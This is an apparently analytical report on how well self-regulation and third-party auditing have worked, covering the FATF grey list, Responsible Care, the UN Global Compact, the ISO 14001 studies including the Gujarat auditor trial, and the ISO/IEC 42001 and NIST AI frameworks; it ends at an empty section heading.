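These results contrast with FATF's country ratings, in which its mostly wealthy members score far higher than other countries. The experiment tested whether private firms followed one rule, while the ratings also cover police, courts and supervisors. A country can score well overall and still have firms that will sell a company to someone they have not identified.

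### Who bears the pressure

Most countries on the grey list are poor or middle-income. When FATF added Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands, the only Global North places on the list were the British Virgin Islands, Bulgaria and Monaco, according to Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Bulgaria and Monaco have since left. FATF rates non-members as less effective, which partly justifies this pattern, but the shell-company experiment suggests that important weaknesses in rich countries do not lead to listing. Tom Keatinge, then director at the Royal United Services Institute's centre for financial crime research, wanted "higher standards" for the financial centres that still handle illicit money, as quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

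Banks can also cut off legitimate customers, a practice known as de-risking. A fall in capital inflows includes honest investment and ordinary trade payments, and none of the estimates above measure how much criminal money stopped moving. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Some business may also move to informal money transfers or cryptocurrency, which are harder for authorities to trace. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in repeated rounds of superficial compliance.

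FATF changed its listing criteria in October 2024, partly in response to such concerns. Under the new rules, a country with poor evaluation results becomes a priority for review if it meets one of three conditions, according to FATF (2024):

- it is a FATF member;
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks;
- its financial sector has more than $10 billion in assets, measured by broad money, which is mainly cash and bank deposits.

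The threshold for broad money had been $5 billion. Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed are now exempt from review unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. FATF can give those it does review two years to make progress before it decides whether to list them. It expected the changes to halve the number of countries with limited resources that it lists in the next round.

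That round began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. FATF planned to evaluate countries more often, concentrate on their largest risks and give more weight to whether laws work. In 2022 it had also agreed on tougher ownership rules, which require every country to have a register of companies' real owners or an equivalent system. These changes address the gap between law and practice more directly than the new listing criteria do. They could also make the grey list harder to leave, since a record of successful investigations takes years to build, compared with the weeks a parliament may need to pass a law.

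It is too early to tell whether the new criteria have shifted pressure towards richer countries. The June 2026 list still included Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, which FATF had listed after earlier evaluations. That month FATF also added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, 2026). In October it warned Vietnam about slow reform, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

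## Responsible Care and the UN Global Compact

A country that breaks its commitments to FATF may end up on a public list. Companies risked much less by breaking their commitments under Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, or the UN Global Compact, a UN programme on corporate conduct. Both programmes relied on companies' promises, much as AI developers' safety pledges do, and had no outside checks at first. Researchers comparing members with non-members have found little sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but some evidence that it reduced accidents. The Global Compact seems to have done little to change listed companies, though it may have had more effect on privately owned ones.

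### An industry with one reputation

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The industry's own polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company with a good safety record could therefore do little to protect its reputation.

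The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all members to take part. It had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. They promised to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as emergency planning, waste and transport.

The codes described what a company should organise but did not specify the results it should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning its production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".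 When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals can impose on one another.

Companies that share a reputation all have a reason to want such a programme, but each also has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose an industry has 100 equal companies. Each company that cleans up spends 10 and improves the industry's reputation enough to earn the whole industry 50, or 0.5 per company. If all 100 clean up, each spends 10 and gains 50. But a company that does nothing while the others clean up saves 10 and loses only 0.5. A dominant company that receives 30% of the benefit, however, gets back 15 for the same 10, so it has a reason to clean up whatever the others do.

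Joining also costs much less than cleaning up. After an accident, a member that has changed nothing can still cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Companies with the worst records have the most to gain from this protection. Companies outside the association can also free-ride, since non-members still benefit from its lobbying, as Nash notes in a study of trade associations' environmental codes.

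### Who joined, and what happened to pollution

Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members before the programme has had any effect. Because of this selection problem, a simple comparison overstates the programme's benefit if companies that were already cutting pollution join, and understates it if companies whose pollution is hard to reduce join to deflect criticism. Researchers cannot know in advance which kind of company is more common.

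King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from a government register to which plants must report their toxic emissions, whether or not the owner belongs to the association. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless alcohol. They then calculated:

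relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry

In 1990 members emitted more than expected, though some of the difference may reflect more careful reporting. They also tended to work in dirtier branches of the chemical industry. Large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals were especially likely to belong.

King and Lenox first compared members with non-members, controlling for size, starting emissions and other recorded characteristics, and found that members improved more slowly. To deal with selection, they then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies. In this comparison, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. The estimate relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore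 good evidence that members did not improve faster than non-members, but weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could report a large cut that Responsible Care had not caused. Non-members also began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members misses part of the programme's benefit.

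Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* deals with selection by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has to spend the money anyway, which makes Responsible Care cheaper to join. Joining brings all of Dow's plants into the programme, including one in Louisiana, where pressure in New Jersey should not directly change pollution. The study could therefore compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join, and attribute the difference to the programme. For companies with only one plant, it used other facts, such as whether the owner had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

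The method would fail if Dow also used New Jersey's cleaner technology in Louisiana. Statistical tests showed no sign of this, though they cannot rule it out.

The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Emissions at all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so joining would have offset nearly four years of reductions. An earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, had found no statistically significant average effect. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

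### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers found a clear benefit for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They again accounted for selection by using outside reasons to join, in this case pollution rules that put pressure on the parent company but should not affect accidents at a particular plant. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%, which implies a fall from about 4.3 accidents to 1.3.

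A second method estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. It matched members' plants with non-members' plants that looked similar in the data, so it could not correct for unrecorded differences. The true reduction could be far below 69.3%, but even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion damages the owner's plant and stops production, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. An accident had also ruined the industry's reputation. If this explanation is right, members put into practice the codes that served their own interests, even though nobody outside the association checked.

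### Adding outside auditors

The association introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not check for legal violations or measure emissions. In 2002 it announced a larger overhaul. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's findings, the head of Responsible Care replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

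The old codes had also fallen behind the law. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Certification became mandatory in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass audits by independent firms at their headquarters and some of their plants, and they had to renew the certificate every three years. They could combine this certification with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions.

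The final version of the study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification with the change at non-members' plants over the same period, which accounts for members having had higher emissions from the start. They also corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions.

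Vidovic and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in their first draft, in May 2013, where they reported a significant fall in emissions. By December the result depended on how they measured the fall. They found weak evidence that members' emissions fell somewhat more than non-members' in pounds, but they fell no faster in percentage terms. Members had higher emissions to begin with, so an equal percentage cut removed more pounds. For example, a 20% cut removes 20 pounds from a member that emits 100, but 10 pounds from a non-member that emits 50.

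Certification does not seem to have reduced accidents further either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same 15 years and found no statistically significant average effect. These studies measure what the audits added to Responsible Care, and they could have missed a small or delayed benefit. The December 2013 draft on pollution did show signs of a larger fall in 2009 and 2010.

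The most likely reason for the weak results is that the auditors certified a management system, which a company could run exactly as required while still setting itself easy goals.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It gives no figures for similar non-members, so it does not show whether members performed better. The studies also cover only the United States. According to *Voluntary Codes*, which includes a case study of the Canadian programme, chemical associations in many other countries did not make Responsible Care a condition of membership.

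King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, whose own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, was backed by a regulator. The institute twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not explain all of the institute's success. King's later account nevertheless lists impartial evaluation, and either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, as common features of programmes that work.

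### The UN Global Compact and its annual report

The Global Compact has even less power over its members. The UN launched it in July 2000 with nine principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and added a tenth, on corruption, in 2004. A company joins by sending a letter of support from its chief executive. John Ruggie, the main thinker behind the Compact, described its core as a "learning forum" and hoped that good practices would drive out bad ones through dialogue, openness and competition. The Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy* states that the programme has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor participants' performance.

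The Compact's main requirement is an annual Communication on Progress, in which a senior executive restates the company's support and the company fills in a questionnaire or submits a sustainability report. The Compact's website lists companies that miss the 31 July deadline as "non-communicating". According to Consultancy.eu's *Submitting the Communication on Progress to the UNGC*, those that still have not filed by the end of 2026 will lose their membership on 1 January 2027, and the Compact will publish their names. They can rejoin by sending a new letter from the chief executive and completing the questionnaire.

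The Compact does enforce this rule. It first removed companies in January 2008, when it delisted 394, according to a press release on CSRwire. By October 2009 it had removed more than 1,000, as Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008* reported. Other companies have kept joining despite the removals. In the second half of 2014 the Compact expelled 372 companies and gained 729, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*.

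These expulsions show that the Compact checks whether companies file, but a company can file on time and still treat its workers badly. The Compact has a separate procedure for allegations of "systematic or egregious" abuse, which starts with dialogue. It can remove a company as a last resort if the company admits the abuse or a court finds it guilty. It can also remove one whose continued listing would damage the Compact's reputation.

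### Cheap and costly improvements

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested whether learning and peer pressure could work without enforcement. They thought enforcement mattered, and cited the early Responsible Care result, later reversed, as evidence that outside audits improve behaviour. Their own data covered 2,950 large, publicly traded American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which only 42 had joined the Compact.

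Berliner and Prakash used ratings from a research firm that gives each company points for "strengths" and "concerns". A company can usually gain a strength cheaply, for example by starting a recycling programme, but removing a concern often means changing the business itself. They cite earlier research that found a link between environmental concerns and actual pollution, but no link for strengths.

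| | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Recycling, pollution-prevention programmes, use of clean energy | Hazardous waste, substantial emissions, trouble with regulators |
| Human rights | Written policies, openness about overseas suppliers | Labour controversies in the supply chain, operations in Burma |
| Average change after joining, compared with non-members | 1.13 more | 0.53 more |

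Members therefore gained about one extra strength, but also half an extra concern. They already had more of both before they joined, so the selection problem applies here too. Companies that have attracted criticism may join to repair their reputations.

Berliner and Prakash dealt with this in three ways. They compared the change in each member's ratings after it joined with changes at non-members. They also matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profit. This reduced the estimated rise in concerns by about a third, or by half when they matched within industries, so part of the original difference probably came from the kind of company that joins. Finally, they used the number of other companies in the same industry that had joined, in the United States and abroad, as an outside influence on whether a company joined. That method is open to doubt, because a scandal could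 push a whole industry towards the Compact and also raise the number of concerns in members' ratings.

Concerns rose under all three methods. The study included only 42 members, and its ratings depend partly on public controversy, so it does not establish that joining made companies behave worse. It is better evidence that membership failed to bring costly improvements.

A larger study, Li and Wu's *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* (2020), used worldwide records of harmful incidents involving companies from 2007 to 2015. Privately owned companies had significantly fewer incidents after they joined the Compact, but companies listed on a stock exchange did not. The result for listed companies is consistent with Berliner and Prakash, who studied only listed companies.

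Li and Wu tested whether the difference arose because better-intentioned private companies were more likely to join. Neither this nor differences in media attention, country or date of joining accounted for the result. They conclude that conflicts between shareholders and the other people a company affects are the most likely reason that listed companies joined without changing what they did.

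## ISO 14001 certification

Responsible Care members could combine their certificate with one for ISO 14001, the world's most widely used standard for environmental management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, launched the standard in 1996. It spread partly because large manufacturers demanded it from their suppliers. Studies disagree about whether certified plants pollute less. Some of the best evidence on outside auditing comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits, rather than ISO 14001 audits, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors in the trial reported far more honestly when the plants they checked no longer chose and paid them.

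### A management system with no pollution limit

To obtain a certificate, a facility has to review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign staff responsibility for it and set up a way to correct problems. ISO 14001 sets no fixed limit on pollution. Suppose one paint factory releases 10 tonnes of solvent a year and aims for 9, while another of the same size releases 100 tonnes and aims for 98. Both can hold the certificate if they run the required system and obey the law.

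ISO 14001 might reduce environmental violations, according to Potoski and Prakash in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). Some plants break environmental rules because managers do not know what the rules require, and regular internal checks can catch these problems early. Outside audits may also discourage deliberate violations. But firms with poor legal records can still be certified. They must commit to better compliance but do not have to demonstrate it to keep the certificate, and Potoski and Prakash found no apparent mechanism for punishing firms that fell short.

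ISO published a new edition of ISO 14001 in April 2026 and says the standard's purpose is unchanged. According to *ISO 14001 revision*, a guide by the certifier DNV, the drafters aimed to clarify existing requirements and limit new ones. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, follows the same general model as ISO 14001.

### Who checks the firm, and who pays

ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone. A firm hires a certification body, such as BSI or Bureau Veritas, whose auditors decide whether the firm's management system meets the standard. A national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. In Britain, UKAS accredits BSI. Auditors usually return every year, and the firm must go through a fuller audit every three years to renew its certificate, according to Sustainability Magazine's *Top 10* (2025).

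The firm pays the certifier, and the certifier generally pays fees to the accreditation body. A certifier that refuses a certificate may therefore lose the customer to a more lenient rival. Firms can also audit themselves and declare that they comply, though ISO encourages them to use an outside certifier. Potoski and Prakash cite an estimate from 2000 that setting up the system and paying for the first audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

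More than 670,000 organisations were certified in the ISO Survey for 2024, according to CSQA's *The new ISO 14001:2026 has been published*. China had 381,019 certificates that year, more than half of the total (GlobalSTD, 2025).

Changes in the total number of certificates can be misleading because the survey covers only those that accredited certifiers report (ISO, 2017). The count fell from 529,853 in 2022 to 300,410 in 2023, but China's accreditation body did not take part in 2023, according to *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025), a chart from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. The agency also warns that later figures cannot be compared with earlier ones because the method changed in 2018. ISO counted 348,218 certificates and 568,518 sites in 2020, because one certificate can cover several sites.

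### Demand from buyers

Many American companies at first waited to see whether ISO 14001 would catch on. Chemical Processing's *Get the most from ISO 14001* attributes much of the standard's acceptance to the three big American carmakers, which told suppliers to get certified by a deadline. A supplier that refused could lose one of its largest customers.

Ordinary consumers seem to have mattered less. Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three certified plants, and only one described the certificate as a signal to consumers. Another said that suppliers and vendors noticed it but doubted that most consumers did. All nine regulators they contacted thought that certified firms were showing some commitment to the environment. One, from Wisconsin, called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among programmes of its kind, but said that very few regulators would give a certified plant an "auto pass".

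Demand for certification spread through trade. In a 2006 study of 108 countries, Prakash and Potoski found that firms were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 when it was already common in their country's main export markets. Where a country exported therefore mattered, as well as how much. A factory that sold mainly to Western Europe, which had about half of the world's certified facilities in 1999, had more reason to get certified than one that sold mainly to the United States, which had fewer than 5%.

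Exports may influence ISO 14001 adoption less than the published research suggests. In *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, Liston-Heyes and Heyes combined the results of earlier studies and found substantial publication bias, which arises when journals are more likely to publish some results than others.

When buyers demand certification, suppliers have a strong reason to get certified but a weaker reason to pollute less. A buyer that asks only for the certificate cannot tell how strict the audit was, so a supplier can save money by choosing the most lenient certifier the buyer will accept. This makes the certificate a less reliable signal of environmental performance.

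### Compliance and pollution at American plants

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities that were large enough sources of air pollution to face special rules under the Clean Air Act. By December 2001, 151 of these facilities had ISO 14001 certificates. For each facility, Potoski and Prakash measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as breaking air pollution rules. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year.

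That simple comparison suffers from the selection problem. Plants with middling legal records, for example, were the most likely to join. In the model, a plant that had broken the rules about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8% chance of joining, compared with about 1% for plants that had always or never complied.

To correct for this, Potoski and Prakash first estimated each plant's chance of joining from characteristics such as its size, past compliance, emissions and number of inspections. They then used these estimates to adjust the comparison between certified and uncertified plants. After the adjustment, certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they describe as about 7%, or 25 days a year.

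Most of this effect comes from the adjustment, which implies that the certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the certificate. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 14 points, or from four days a year to more than 50.

The adjustment works best if something affects whether a plant joins but has no direct effect on its compliance. Potoski and Prakash used emissions, reasoning that clean air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures rather than amounts of pollution. But a plant with higher emissions may have more equipment to maintain and more rules to break, so emissions could affect compliance directly. The result held without this assumption, though the adjustment then relies on a statistical assumption about the plants' unmeasured differences. The timing is also imprecise,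 since some plants may have been certified after some of the months in the data. The study is reasonable evidence that certification improved legal compliance, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Better compliance does not necessarily mean less pollution, so *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined emissions directly. It covered more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after controlling for other differences. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019), a later study of toxic releases from American makers of transport equipment, found signs of a benefit among large firms. These results are more favourable than those for Responsible Care, where outside certification of a similar management system had no discernible effect on emissions.

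### Plants that use the system and plants that file it

In 2011, Aravind and Christmann compared facilities by how thoroughly they had implemented ISO 14001. As a group, certified plants did not perform significantly better on environmental measures than uncertified ones. Plants that had implemented the standard well did outperform uncertified plants, while those that had implemented it poorly did not differ significantly from them.

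Differences in how well plants implement ISO 14001 could help explain why studies disagree about its effect on pollution. If half of certified plants cut pollution by 10% and the other half change nothing, the average reduction is 5%, which a small study could easily miss. A sample with more diligent plants would show a larger benefit. But plants that implement the standard well may also have better managers, who would have reduced pollution without it.

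Olivier Boiral, a management researcher at Université Laval in Quebec, had earlier interviewed people at certified organisations about what happened between audits. They described paperwork that staff prepared for the auditor and that had little to do with daily work. An outside auditor who mainly examines documents may not detect this decoupling of policy from practice, because the documents will be in order.

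Boiral later helped conduct a systematic review, which finds and selects studies by fixed rules so that reviewers cannot simply choose the ones they like. In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) began with 2,796 papers published between 1996 and 2015 and kept the 94 that met their standards for relevance and quality. Some of the research they discuss found better legal compliance and less waste, while other studies found no significant improvement in environmental performance. Researchers measured performance in so many ways that their results were often impossible to compare.

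The review warns that this literature tends to produce predictable and optimistic results. Many studies used similar methods and focused on a few countries that do not reflect where certificates are held. Among newer reviews, *ISO 14001 standard* (Sartor, Orzes and colleagues, 2019) also found conflicting results, and *ISO 14001 and corporate financial performance* (Benzidia, Rahoui and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect on profits as still debated.

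*ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions*, an article from Estonia's national standards body, EVS, describes a study of 83 countries over more than two decades. The study found that countries with more certificates had lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output. EVS has an interest in promoting standards, and national figures cannot show whether the certified firms were the ones that reduced emissions. Economies that are becoming more efficient for other reasons may also be gaining certificates. The link was strongest in countries with good governance and effective enforcement, so regulators may be partly responsible for the lower emissions.

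### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers rarely know what an auditor should have found. To find out, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent a second team to measure the same pollution in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied legally required audits in Gujarat, not ISO 14001 audits.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. Plants that submitted no audit risked closure.

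But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and some auditors seemed to charge too little to be doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues left 240 of them under the usual system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one with four changes:

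- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

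Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning their auditors. The table compares the two sets of readings, using the study's estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
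| Excess reported by auditors | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors had often reported figures just inside the limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, they reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but rechecks found only 19% in that range. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% in that range and rechecks found 14%, so some false reporting continued.

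In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at plants where the central fund paid them than at plants that had hired them directly, so better auditors volunteering for the new system cannot explain the result.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and using it as the unit lets researchers combine pollutants measured in different units. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

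The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Pollution can fall without a clear rise in compliance when plants start far above the limit. For example, among plants whose waste water received no further treatment, the average reading on one measure of water pollution was 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that average to about 148, a useful improvement but still almost five times the limit.

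The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10%. Because the estimated reduction depends on these dirty plants, it is sensitive to a few extreme readings in the comparison group. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were real.

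The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests this payment helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also followed the new system for only two years, and warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

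### What carries over to ISO 14001

Duflo and colleagues name ISO 14001 certification as another market in which the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. Their trial is strong evidence that this arrangement can corrupt audits, even when auditors need official approval and can lose it for cheating. So an accreditation body's power to withdraw approval from a certifier does not guarantee honest certification. The accreditor also has to check audits for accuracy often enough that certifiers worry about being caught.

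The 80% fall in false reports cannot be applied directly to ISO 14001 certification. Auditors in Gujarat compared pollution with a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement. An ISO 14001 auditor judges whether a management system meets the standard, which leaves more room for honest disagreement and makes it harder to prove that a report is false. There is also no evidence that false reports are as common among ISO 14001 certifiers. A large certifier may protect its reputation more carefully than a small audit firm in Gujarat, although Duflo and colleagues note that even the big American financial auditors and rating agencies have not always been reliable.

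The effect on pollution is even harder to transfer to ISO 14001. Plants in Gujarat cleaned up when a regulator that could shut them down began to receive accurate reports. ISO 14001 sets no pollution limits of its own for a more honest audit to check, and the main penalty for failing the audit would be losing the certificate. That loss could matter a great deal to a supplier whose largest customer requires certification, but the supplier could keep its certificate by fixing its management system without reducing its emissions.

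Assigning auditors would also be harder in a voluntary scheme. Plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were given because the law required an audit. A firm that disliked its assigned ISO 14001 auditor could give up the certificate or, if only some certifiers joined the scheme, hire a certifier outside it. Large buyers could prevent firms from switching certifiers this way by accepting certificates only from auditors the buyers had chosen and paid themselves.

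## ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI framework

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO 14001 to artificial intelligence. An organisation sets up a system for managing its AI work, and an outside auditor checks that system, not the safety of any model. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. The main American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, free guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST issues no certificates for it. Some American states have offered legal protection to companies that follow documents of this kind. The European Union has ordered its own standards because the international ones did not fully fit its AI Act.

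### What an organisation has to do

ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. It has ten clauses and four annexes, according to DQS, a certification company. Three clauses cover preliminaries such as definitions. The other seven require managers to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, train staff, keep records, review how well the management system works and correct problems. Managers must also assess how each AI system could affect individuals and society, as well as the organisation.

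One annex of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, or specific precautions. They include recording where training data came from, testing a system before release and giving outsiders a way to report harm. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires policies, roles and risk controls instead of assessing a single tool, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), an announcement from Canada's national standards body. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate, specify tests that a model must pass or prohibit any use of AI. A developer could therefore run the required management system well and still release a dangerous model, if its managers had assessed the danger and accepted it.

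NIST's framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might put someone in charge of the software (govern), list the patients it could harm (map), test how often it misses a tumour (measure) and decide when a doctor must check the result (manage). Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework leaves the hospital to decide how many missed tumours are too many.

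### One certification, step by step

Suppose a company sells employers a program that ranks job applicants and a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. To get certified, the company first defines the scope of its management system, meaning the products, offices and activities the system covers. It includes both products.

The company then looks for what could go wrong. In a trial, the ranking program shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under a common American rule of thumb, a rate below 80% of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no thresholds, so the company has to choose its own.

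An international standard could not easily provide the number. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. One said that a standard based on the American rule would be illegal to use under the United Kingdom's equality laws.

Next, the company decides how to reduce the risk. It might retrain the program on different data, repeat the trial before every release and have a recruiter review rejected applications. It writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and those it has left out, with reasons. The statement has to match the company's plan for dealing with each risk, and auditors check it during certification, according to Audit Workshop's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Explained* (2026).

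The outside auditor first reviews the company's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. In this second stage, the auditor might ask to see the latest bias trial and ask who approved the result and what the company did about it, but does not normally repeat the trial. As with ISO 14001, the certificate lasts three years and auditors return annually, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications.

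If the company had set its threshold at 60%, the program would have passed the company's own trial unchanged. A competitor with a 90% threshold would have had to improve the same program. Both companies could obtain the same certificate, although an auditor might ask the first to justify its threshold.

The company could also limit the scope of its certification to the chatbot. The certificate would accurately list that scope, but the company might advertise only that it was certified to ISO/IEC 42001. An employer that bought the ranking program would then have no assurance about it, even though it is more likely than the chatbot to harm applicants. Riskier products take more work to bring up to standard, so a company that wants a certificate cheaply has a reason to leave them out.

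Real certificates can be just as selective. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services: Bedrock (access to AI models), Q Business (a workplace assistant), Textract (document reading) and Transcribe (speech to text). The list did not include Rekognition, which can compare faces. A year later AWS reported that its first annual audit had produced no findings, which is good evidence that it ran the certified system as the standard requires. But Bedrock offers models from several developers, and an audit of AWS's management cannot show how carefully those developers trained them.

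### Rules for the auditors

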